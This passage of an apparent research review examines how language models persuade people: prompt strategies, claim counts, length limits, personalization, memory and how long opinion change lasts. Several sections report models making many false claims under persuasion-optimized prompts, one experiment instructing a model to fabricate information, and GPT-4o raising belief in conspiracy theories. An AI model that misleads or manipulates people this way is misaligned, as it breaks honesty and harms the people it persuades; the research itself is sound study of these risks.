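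A count could also depend on writing style, since one writer may split into three sentences what another puts in one. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis, replacing the count with how strongly participants agreed that they had learned a lot, and the results were much the same. However, people who have just changed their minds may be more likely to feel that they learned something.

### The eight strategies compared

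The information prompt, which told the model to persuade with facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares all eight prompts with the basic one, in points. Its last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used leading commercial models.

| Instruction | Gain, all experiments | Gain, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
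|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 2.29 | 2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategy | 1.37 | 1.87 | 12.4 |
| Parliamentary debate techniques | 1.26 | 1.16 | 12.8 |
| Other people agree | 0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Models were generally more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more claims. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because only eight instructions were compared.

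The clearest exception is the instruction to point out that other people agree. In the third experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive, possibly because facts about what other people think are weak reasons to change one's mind. If so, the kind of claim matters as well as the number.

### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference in persuasion between all their experimental conditions the number of claims could explain. Each condition was a combination of model, post-training, instruction and personalization. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then measured how much this number improved predictions of people's final opinions. The improvement was 44% as large as the improvement from using everything they knew about the condition,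 and 75% as large among models with developer post-training.

These percentages measure how well the number of claims predicts persuasion, not how much persuasion the claims cause. A better model may both make more claims and choose better arguments, and the calculation attributes the effect of both to the claims.

On open models, the reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points with only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Most of the rest probably came from something else, such as choosing more relevant arguments.

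Differences in persuasiveness between commercial models are also hard to explain by the number of facts they state. The next table shows results from the third experiment, where about half of the conversations also used the reward model.

| Model | Claims, other instructions | Claims, information prompt | Effect, other instructions | Effect, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
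| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 9.0 | 11.8 |

All four models became more persuasive with the information prompt. But Grok-3, which made the most claims under either kind of instruction, was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. With the information prompt, it made more than three times as many claims as the older GPT-4o but was only 1.4 points more persuasive.

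### Why random instructions settle only part of the question

Because the instructions were assigned at random, the information prompt very likely caused the gain of 2.29 points. This does not show that the facts caused it, because a model trying to give more evidence may also write longer messages, sound more like an expert and ask fewer questions. If length caused the gain, the more persuasive conversations would still contain more claims.

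The comparison also depends on how well models carry out the other strategies. Deep canvassing, for example, uses part of a short conversation for questions, and it may work less well when the listener knows a machine is asking. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations and found that models mostly followed their assigned strategy, but no human checked those grades. They conclude only that these strategies worked less well as current models used them.

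### Limiting a model to human speed and length

The expert-persuader study has a stronger test. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the models and the information prompt the same but limited the length and speed of the models' replies. In the first experiment, the models had written 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

The researchers delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, which was easy. Controlling length was harder, because some models kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

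target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average length so far, and p is the share of the planned data they had already collected. Suppose they wanted 51 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through data collection. The target for the remaining messages would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

The restricted models averaged 55 words per reply. They made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). The unrestricted models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted models did no better than those debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

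Participants' ratings are consistent with the explanation that models persuade by providing information. The restricted models scored about 12 points lower on a 0–100 scale for both how strong their arguments were and how much people learned. They scored 6 to 7 points lower for how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation. The restricted models seemed more human, by 7.5 points, but this did not make up for the lost persuasiveness.

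The total amount of information seems to matter more than its density. The restricted models wrote an estimated 350 words per conversation instead of roughly 1,900 (words per reply multiplied by turns). They made about two thirds fewer claims in total but more per hundred words (about 3.4 instead of 1.9), and they were still less persuasive.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of claims either, because the restricted models also wrote less and replied more slowly. The delay doesn't seem to have made people leave early, since conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the restricted models and 6.5 with the unrestricted ones. In a separate analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

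### Does each additional claim add less?

The restriction removed about 25 claims. At the Levers study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, the models should have lost 7.5 points, but they lost 4.2. Even at 0.23 points per claim, the low end of the interval for that rate, they should have lost about 5.8. Shorter or slower replies may have caused part of the actual loss, so removing the claims may have caused a loss of less than 4.2 points.

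The simplest explanation is that claims have diminishing returns, like model scale. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims:

effect = a + b × ln(claims)

With the losses above, b is 4.2 / ln(37/12), or about 3.7. On this curve, doubling the number of claims always adds 2.6 points. The 13th claim adds 0.30 points, and the 38th adds 0.10.

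The Levers study shows a similar sign. A straight line through the averages for the eight instructions has a slope of about 0.4 points per claim in each of the earlier experiments, but only about 0.26 in the third, where the models made many more claims.

However, the same curve does not fit both studies. In the third Levers experiment, the information prompt raised the number of claims from 4.3 with the basic prompt to 21.8. The curve above predicts a gain of about 6 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. The restriction may have removed more than claims, or the information prompt may have replaced some useful content with facts. The studies also used different issues and mostly different models.

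The debaters do not fit the curve well either. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, but this was only 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. If only the number of claims mattered, the restricted models, with 12 claims, should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. The two groups tied, so the debaters were apparently more persuasive per claim.

Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims still explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and models. The estimated difference was 0.9 points in the models' favor when the restricted models were excluded and 1.4 points in the humans' favor when they were included. The number of claims may therefore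 account for most of the models' lead, but this result depends on comparing averages across a small number of conditions.

### Three ways that more claims could persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues give three explanations for their result, and their data can't separate them:

- Each claim may add a little to the case, so that more claims mean a stronger argument.
- More claims may make it likelier that a person hears the one argument that matters to them.
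- People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

If the second explanation is right, adding claims should have diminishing returns. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing someone's mind. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 37 claims, about triple the number, the chance is 85%, which is less than double.

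Researchers could test these explanations by writing messages of the same length with different numbers of strong and weak claims. If people need to hear the right argument, a persuader who knows which one it is could do just as well with a few claims as with many. If people instead respond to the number of claims, adding weak ones should help about as much as adding strong ones.

The researchers also mention that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. In that case, the length and speed of the messages would make them more persuasive by weakening resistance, even if the facts themselves had little effect.

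A more confident tone is a less likely explanation. Models used fewer words that express certainty than the human persuaders did, though they also hedged less, and adjusting for such words did not reduce the models' lead. The humans' choice of strategy doesn't explain that lead either. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

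### When asking for facts backfired

The Yale benchmark is the main evidence against a simple rule that more facts are better. Chen and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot either the Levers study's information prompt or a plain request to persuade. In their first experiment, chatbots given the information prompt increased the share of supporters by 13.9 percentage points on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3 for the plain request. On immigration, the information prompt did worse, with a gain of 19.6 points compared with 21.0. They conclude that the information prompt had no overall advantage.

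The models differed greatly, which the average does not show. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side. The last column shows the change in average opinion after converting the five-point scale to 0–100, with each step worth 25 points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change in average opinion, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 2.2 |
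| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −5.9 |

The results for average opinion are closer to those of the Levers study than the headline conclusion suggests. In August, the three models other than GPT-4.1 gained 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.3 in the Levers study. Including GPT-4.1 lowers the average gain to about 1 point, with a margin of error of at most 1.2, so a modest overall benefit is still possible.

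The drop for the GPT models is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of at most 3.2 points, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern in a separate experiment. Of the eight combinations of model and prompt in November, GPT-5 with the plain prompt was the most persuasive, but it was close to the bottom with the information prompt.

The best clues come from GPT-5, because a technical fault destroyed the GPT-4.1 transcripts. GPT-5.2 rated the November conversations from 1 to 5 on ten features, and its ratings correlated with a human assistant's on a sample of 100. The table shows how the information prompt changed some of these features for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

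| Feature | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information | Claude, plain | Claude, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources and numbers | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Questions about the person | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Rapport | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Appeals to values | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Calls to action | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

GPT-5 and Claude both cited far more evidence when told to. Claude still asked almost as many questions as before, but GPT-5 asked far fewer, and it hedged more than any other model. The information prompt may have helped Claude because it added facts and otherwise changed the conversation little. It may have hurt GPT-5 because the facts displaced tactics that had been persuading people.

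Chen and colleagues' analysis gives this some support. Opinions changed less in conversations with more hedging and more in conversations with more calls to action. Named sources and numbers had no detectable association with opinion change. The researchers caution that these findings are only associations. For example, a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a politician to someone who already agrees with it, so the call to action may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

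Other differences from the Levers study may have contributed. The Yale benchmark covered only two issues and moved people on automatically after 500 seconds, which gave them little time to read long messages full of evidence. Chen and colleagues also didn't count claims. A conversation can contain many checkable claims without naming a source or giving a number, so GPT-5 may have been more informative with the plain prompt than its low rating for evidence suggests.

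GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both gained from the information prompt in the Levers study, so the result can't simply be a weakness of OpenAI's models. The result also affects comparisons between companies. If GPT-5.4 responds to the information prompt as GPT-5 did, the expert-persuader study, which used that prompt, underestimated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be.

### What happens without facts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied conversations about candidates in three national elections. Models instructed not to use facts and evidence were less persuasive.

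Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to state facts may make it worse in general. It may become vague or fail to answer a direct question, which could make it less persuasive even if the facts themselves did little to persuade people.

The two teams' findings are compatible, however. If each additional claim adds less than the one before, forbidding a model to state facts can make it much less persuasive, while asking it for more facts than usual may help only a little.

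### Persuasive settings and false claims

Most claims in the Levers study were accurate. Their average accuracy rating was 77 out of 100, and 81% scored above 50. But the information prompt reduced accuracy in all four models in the third experiment. The table's figures for false claims are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the share rated inaccurate.

| Model | Accurate, other instructions | Accurate, information prompt | False claims, other instructions | False claims, information prompt |
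|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% | 3.5 | 19.4 |

Models prompted to use information made more true claims, but also many more false ones. With the newer GPT-4o, true claims rose from about 7 to 17 per conversation. Accuracy probably fell because a model uses the best-known evidence first and then has to rely on facts it recalls less reliably.

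The same trade-off appeared elsewhere in the Levers study. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in open models, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. On average, these moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation overall contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

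Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among the chat-tuned open models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points, and the larger models were also more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasion.

Accuracy scores are best compared within one experiment, because the same model scored differently in experiments that used the same list of issues. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, and the older GPT-4o scored 80% and then 89%.

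### Do false claims help a persuader?

More persuasive settings could produce false claims either because falsehoods are persuasive or because models make more mistakes when they make more claims. To test the first explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information in some conversations in the Levers study. This did not make the model more persuasive; its effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt (95% interval 1.74 lower to 0.28 higher).

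This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment mostly compared two similar sets of conversations, so it can't show how persuasive a model would be if it lied often and skillfully.

The researchers also compared all their conditions, adjusting for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, but each inaccurate claim was also associated with a loss of 0.30. Taken literally, a true claim added about 0.3 points and a false one added almost nothing. This difference may partly reflect which models made the false claims, since Grok-3 was both the least accurate and one of the least persuasive.

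In the expert-persuader study, by contrast, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did. Neither study found evidence that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, but their results differ on whether false claims are less persuasive.

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, it may be because people rarely notice them. In the expert-persuader study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Listeners are therefore unlikely to push persuaders toward accuracy, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the responsibility falls mainly on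 those who build and deploy the models.

One simple safeguard is to tell a model to use only accurate information. Costello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Participants talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. The model was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it raised belief much less.

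How much an accuracy requirement reduces a model's persuasiveness probably depends on the position it is arguing for. Most policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model has little need to invent any. A false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence in its favor, so a model that has to stay accurate soon runs out of arguments for it. An instruction to be truthful would then limit persuasion most when the position is false, but only if whoever deploys the model includes that instruction.

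## Does tailoring the argument to the person help?

Giving a model information about the person it is talking to makes it only slightly more persuasive on average. In the Levers study, which gives by far the most precise estimate, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Some studies report much larger benefits, but they mostly compared a tailored message with a human opponent or with a message tailored to a different kind of person, rather than with a good generic message.

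### When tailoring can pay

Personalization means giving the model data about a person, such as age, party or personality, so it can tailor its argument. Political campaigns call this microtargeting. Tailoring can work only if people differ in which argument persuades them most, not just in how easily they are persuaded.

Suppose a campaign for a higher minimum wage has two arguments, one about fairness and one about helping local businesses. The voters form two groups of equal size. The table shows how many points each argument would move each group in two imaginary cases.

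| Case | Group | Fairness | Local business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 8 |

In case 1, group A is much easier to persuade, but fairness is the better argument for both groups. The campaign should use it for everyone, and knowing who belongs to which group adds nothing. In case 2, fairness is still the better single argument, with an average effect of 7 points. But giving each group its own best argument moves people by 8.5 points on average, a gain of 1.5. In general,

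gain = average effect of each person's best argument − average effect of the best single argument

In case 2, giving each group the wrong argument moves people by only 5 points. An experiment comparing matched with mismatched messages would therefore show a 3.5-point advantage for matching, more than twice what the campaign gains by tailoring instead of sending everyone its best generic message.

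The persuader also has to pick the right argument for each person. If it does so for 70% of people, the average effect is 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.45 points, only 0.45 more than using the fairness argument for everyone. If it is right less than 57% of the time, tailoring does worse. A longer message could also include both arguments, which would reduce the benefit of tailoring.

Some evidence suggests that people differ enough for tailoring to help. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes an experiment by Tappin and colleagues on video ads about two US policies. They measured how more than 23,000 people reacted to different ads and trained an algorithm to predict which ad would work best for whom. They then tested its choices on over 5,000 other people. Choosing ads by one trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone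 the best single ad. Using more traits added no further benefit, and the benefit of tailoring varied substantially between the two policies.

That algorithm learned from people's measured reactions to particular ads. In most of the experiments below, a language model had to infer from a list of traits what would persuade someone who had them.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and the researchers assigned sides at random. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the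 debate.

The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that people ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Personal data | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | 21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |

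According to the paper's abstract, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This is the 81.2% increase in the odds expressed as a probability, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The figure excludes ties, so 50% would mean no advantage.

However, the baseline opponent was a human without data, so this comparison changes two things at once. Isolating personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with and without data. The odds were 48.7% higher with data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). The original paper reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. In September 2026, the *Author Correction* attributed the earlier figure to a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion.

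The corrected result is based on only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, so the benefit of personalization could be large or close to zero.

### Messages matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote messages for people with particular personalities, motivations or moral values, such as one iPhone ad for extraverts and another for introverts. In 20 of 33 tests, people significantly preferred the messages that matched them or were willing to pay more after reading them.

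Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore can't show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts. Only the last study included generic messages. The researchers knew the personalities of its 297 participants from earlier surveys, and showed each of them a personalized and a generic ad for two products.

| Product | Gain in rated effectiveness (7-point scale) | Gain in willingness to pay |
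|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Rome | 0.43 | $117 |
| Nike sneakers | 0.17 (not significant) | $5 (not significant) |

These figures compare people by the first ad they saw for each product. When the researchers instead compared each person's reactions to both ads, the gains for Rome fell to 0.24 points and $58. The personalized ads may also have been longer, since all three personalized Rome examples in the paper are longer than the generic one. Tastes in travel probably vary more than reactions to political arguments, so the Rome result may not carry over to politics.

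Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did study political ads. In each of four studies, between 440 and 804 people in the UK rated ten ads. An algorithm had scored each ad for how well it would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty. The researchers then calculated

mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness score|

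with both measured in standard deviations. For real Facebook ads, each unit of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5. For ads that GPT-3 had rewritten for people high or low in openness, the drop was only 0.01 and not significant. For ChatGPT's versions, it was 0.03.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. They did not measure whether anyone's political opinion changed.

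People may like a tailored message without being more persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's conversational style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they donated.

Telling people about the tailoring does not seem to stop them from preferring matched messages. In one of the studies by Matz and colleagues, telling some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from three studies of political ads with pop-up warnings.

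### Tailored messages against good generic ones

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured people's opinions and compared tailored messages with both generic and mismatched ones. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four issues for 8,587 US adults. Some people read a generic message, others read one tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion and party, and a third group read one tailored to false attributes. A control group read nothing.

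| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic ones. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.226), and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 points, so a real benefit of more than 1 point is unlikely in this setting. Each additional attribute used for tailoring added 0.13 points of persuasive effect, which isn't significant either (p = 0.20).

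Tailored messages outperformed falsely tailored ones by 1.7 points on average (not significant) and by 4.7 points on NATO (significant). Generic messages did even better than tailored ones on NATO, so personalization would have looked better if the experiment had compared tailored messages only with falsely tailored ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why tailoring did not help. The best argument may be much the same for everyone, GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what different groups believe, or it may reduce each group to a stereotype. The first would limit any persuader, while better models or data could overcome the other two.

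Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected in a letter that GPT-4 had hardly personalized the messages and that the experiment used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the tailoring was slight and that other methods might work. But they pointed out that attributes such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information about voters but don't have their psychological profiles.

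Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In two experiments with a combined 3,681 people, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on political topics in schools. Generic and tailored messages were about equally persuasive, and most of the approaches tested moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. Even the two conversational groups, in which the chatbot had each person's background information, were not clearly more persuaded than people who read a generic message.

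One possible reason is that GPT-4 seems to have changed the presentation of these messages more than the argument. When the researchers had GPT-4o summarize each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries for the tailored and generic messages were very similar. If the argument barely changed, tailoring could not take advantage of differences in which argument people find most convincing.

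### Three methods in the Levers study

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways to personalize conversations in the Levers study:

- **Prompting.** The model saw the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age, ideology and party.
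- **A personalized reward model.** The reward model used all of this information to choose the most persuasive reply.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The interval excludes zero, so personalization probably helps, but it increased the effect by only about 5%. The information prompt added five times as many points. At the study's rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, slightly less than a doubling of compute would add as much as personalization did (10^(0.43/1.59) ≈ 1.9).

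### Do the studies really disagree?

The results look much more compatible when we only compare how much tailored and generic arguments from the same model change people's opinions. The table shows estimates from three studies, converted to points on a 0–100 scale.

| Study | Gain from tailoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | About 6 | −0.4 to 12 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | −1.4 | −3.6 to 0.9 |
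| Levers study | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The first row is a rough conversion from odds to points. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that the 81.2% increase in odds corresponded to 0.36 points on their five-point scale, or 9 points on a 100-point scale. At the same rate, the 48.7% increase for personalization alone corresponds to about 6 points.

A true gain of 0.43 points, the gain in the Levers study, lies within all three intervals. The debate study's margin of error was about 6.4 points, 15 times that gain. Only an estimate at least that large would have been significant, so the study could not have detected a gain of 0.43 points. For the same reason, a small experiment that does find a significant benefit from personalization will tend to exaggerate it. If the spread in final opinions is 12.5 points after adjusting for initial ratings, as in the first section's example,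 an experiment would need about 6,500 people per group for the interval around a gain of 0.43 points to barely exclude zero.

Tailoring may also help more in short exchanges than in long conversations. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for several arguments, so choosing the right one could have mattered more. But brevity alone doesn't make tailoring effective, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit in 200-word messages.

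Longer messages could have some of the same effect as personalization, because a message with many claims may include the one that matters to the person even if the model can't predict which one that is.

A chatbot without a profile can also learn about the person during the conversation. If someone objects that a policy would raise their rent, the model can respond to that concern. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds when the model can already adapt during the conversation. To measure the full value of adapting, researchers could give some people arguments that the model had chosen in response to someone else's objections.

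Learning about someone also leaves less time to argue the case, which may be why deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt in the Levers study.

### Does tailoring increase donations?

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested whether tailoring an appeal to the reader affects donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 US adults, each person saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some to a different kind of person. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

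In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts did worse. In the second, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant (p = 0.010) but was only about a quarter of a cent.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4.5's tailoring caused any of that gain, because the averages combine its posts with the human ones. Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves. They suggest that this closer match between writers and readers explains the better result, but that explanation could apply only to the human posts. They found no significant difference between GPT-4.5 and the human writers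 in how well tailoring worked. However, participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale).

False tailoring was more clearly harmful. Participants rated GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts at 4.55, significantly lower than its generic ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, falsely tailored messages were half as persuasive as generic ones (3.1 versus 6.2 points, p = 0.016).

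Outside experiments, a campaign may have to infer someone's traits from old or incomplete data. Both experiments used deliberately wrong profiles, so a profile with one or two mistakes would probably do less harm. But the possible loss from a bad profile seems larger than the gain from a good one, so a persuader with unreliable data may do better with a generic message.

### Long histories and memory

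The personal data in these experiments were a few survey answers or a personality score. An assistant that someone has used for years could know far more, including which arguments had already failed to convince that person. Argyle and colleagues note that information that is hard to obtain might help more than the background facts they used.

*MERIT* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model this kind of memory. It stores four kinds of information from earlier conversations:

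- what happened in each session
- which strategies worked
- how receptive the person seemed
- what concessions they made in negotiations

Without further training, the model uses these records and notes on why particular strategies worked for particular kinds of people. The researchers evaluated the system on PERSIST, a dataset of persuasive interactions that span several years. This kind of evaluation can test whether a model keeps track of a person and adapts its replies, but measuring the effect on opinions requires an experiment with real people.

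Memory could make personalization more effective by revealing differences between people that demographic facts don't capture. It could also let a model learn from how someone reacted, as the algorithm for choosing video ads learned from measured reactions. Neither would help much if the strongest arguments work about equally well on everyone.

There is still little evidence on richer personalization. In their 2025 review, Hölbling and colleagues found only one study that explicitly used personalization. The experiments described here used models from no later than mid-2025, and newer models may be better at inferring what would persuade a particular person. Researchers could test whether memory makes a model more persuasive by recruiting people who have used an assistant for months and randomizing whether it can draw on their past conversations when it tries to persuade them.

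## Do the measured gains last and carry over to ordinary life?

Most of the opinion change that a conversation produces disappears within months, and a chatbot that argued covertly during everyday use moved people far less than one openly persuasive conversation did. The scaling curves in earlier sections measure opinion change right after conversations that people had agreed to have. Nobody has yet measured how model scale affects lasting opinion change, people's actions or persuasion in everyday conversations.

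### How much of the effect remains

Researchers went back to participants in three of the studies already described and asked for their opinions again.

| Study | Persuader | Time since persuasion | Share of immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers study | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% and 42% (two rounds) |
| Yale study of December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Yale study of December 2024 | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 56% |
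| Expert-persuader study | Leading models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Expert-persuader study | Humans | 5 to 10 months | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The expert-persuader study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same policies again, usually about ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

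The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% remained after one month and the effect kept shrinking at that rate, only 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 1.9 points measured at ten months are much more than that, so a small part of the change may last. However, the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies, which covered different issues and used mostly different models.

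Durability also helps show that the immediate effects are real. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants who falsely reported a change of opinion because they guessed what the researchers wanted would be unlikely to keep this up for months. The models' effect also retained at least as large a share of its initial size as the human persuaders' effect did. It would probably have faded faster than theirs if the models had persuaded mainly by leaving people little time to think.

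The models' lead over humans also shrank, from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). If the models' and humans' effects had each kept 14% of their original size, the lead would be about 0.8 points, which is within that interval. The results are therefore compatible with every effect shrinking by the same proportion, which would leave the better persuader ahead by a smaller margin.

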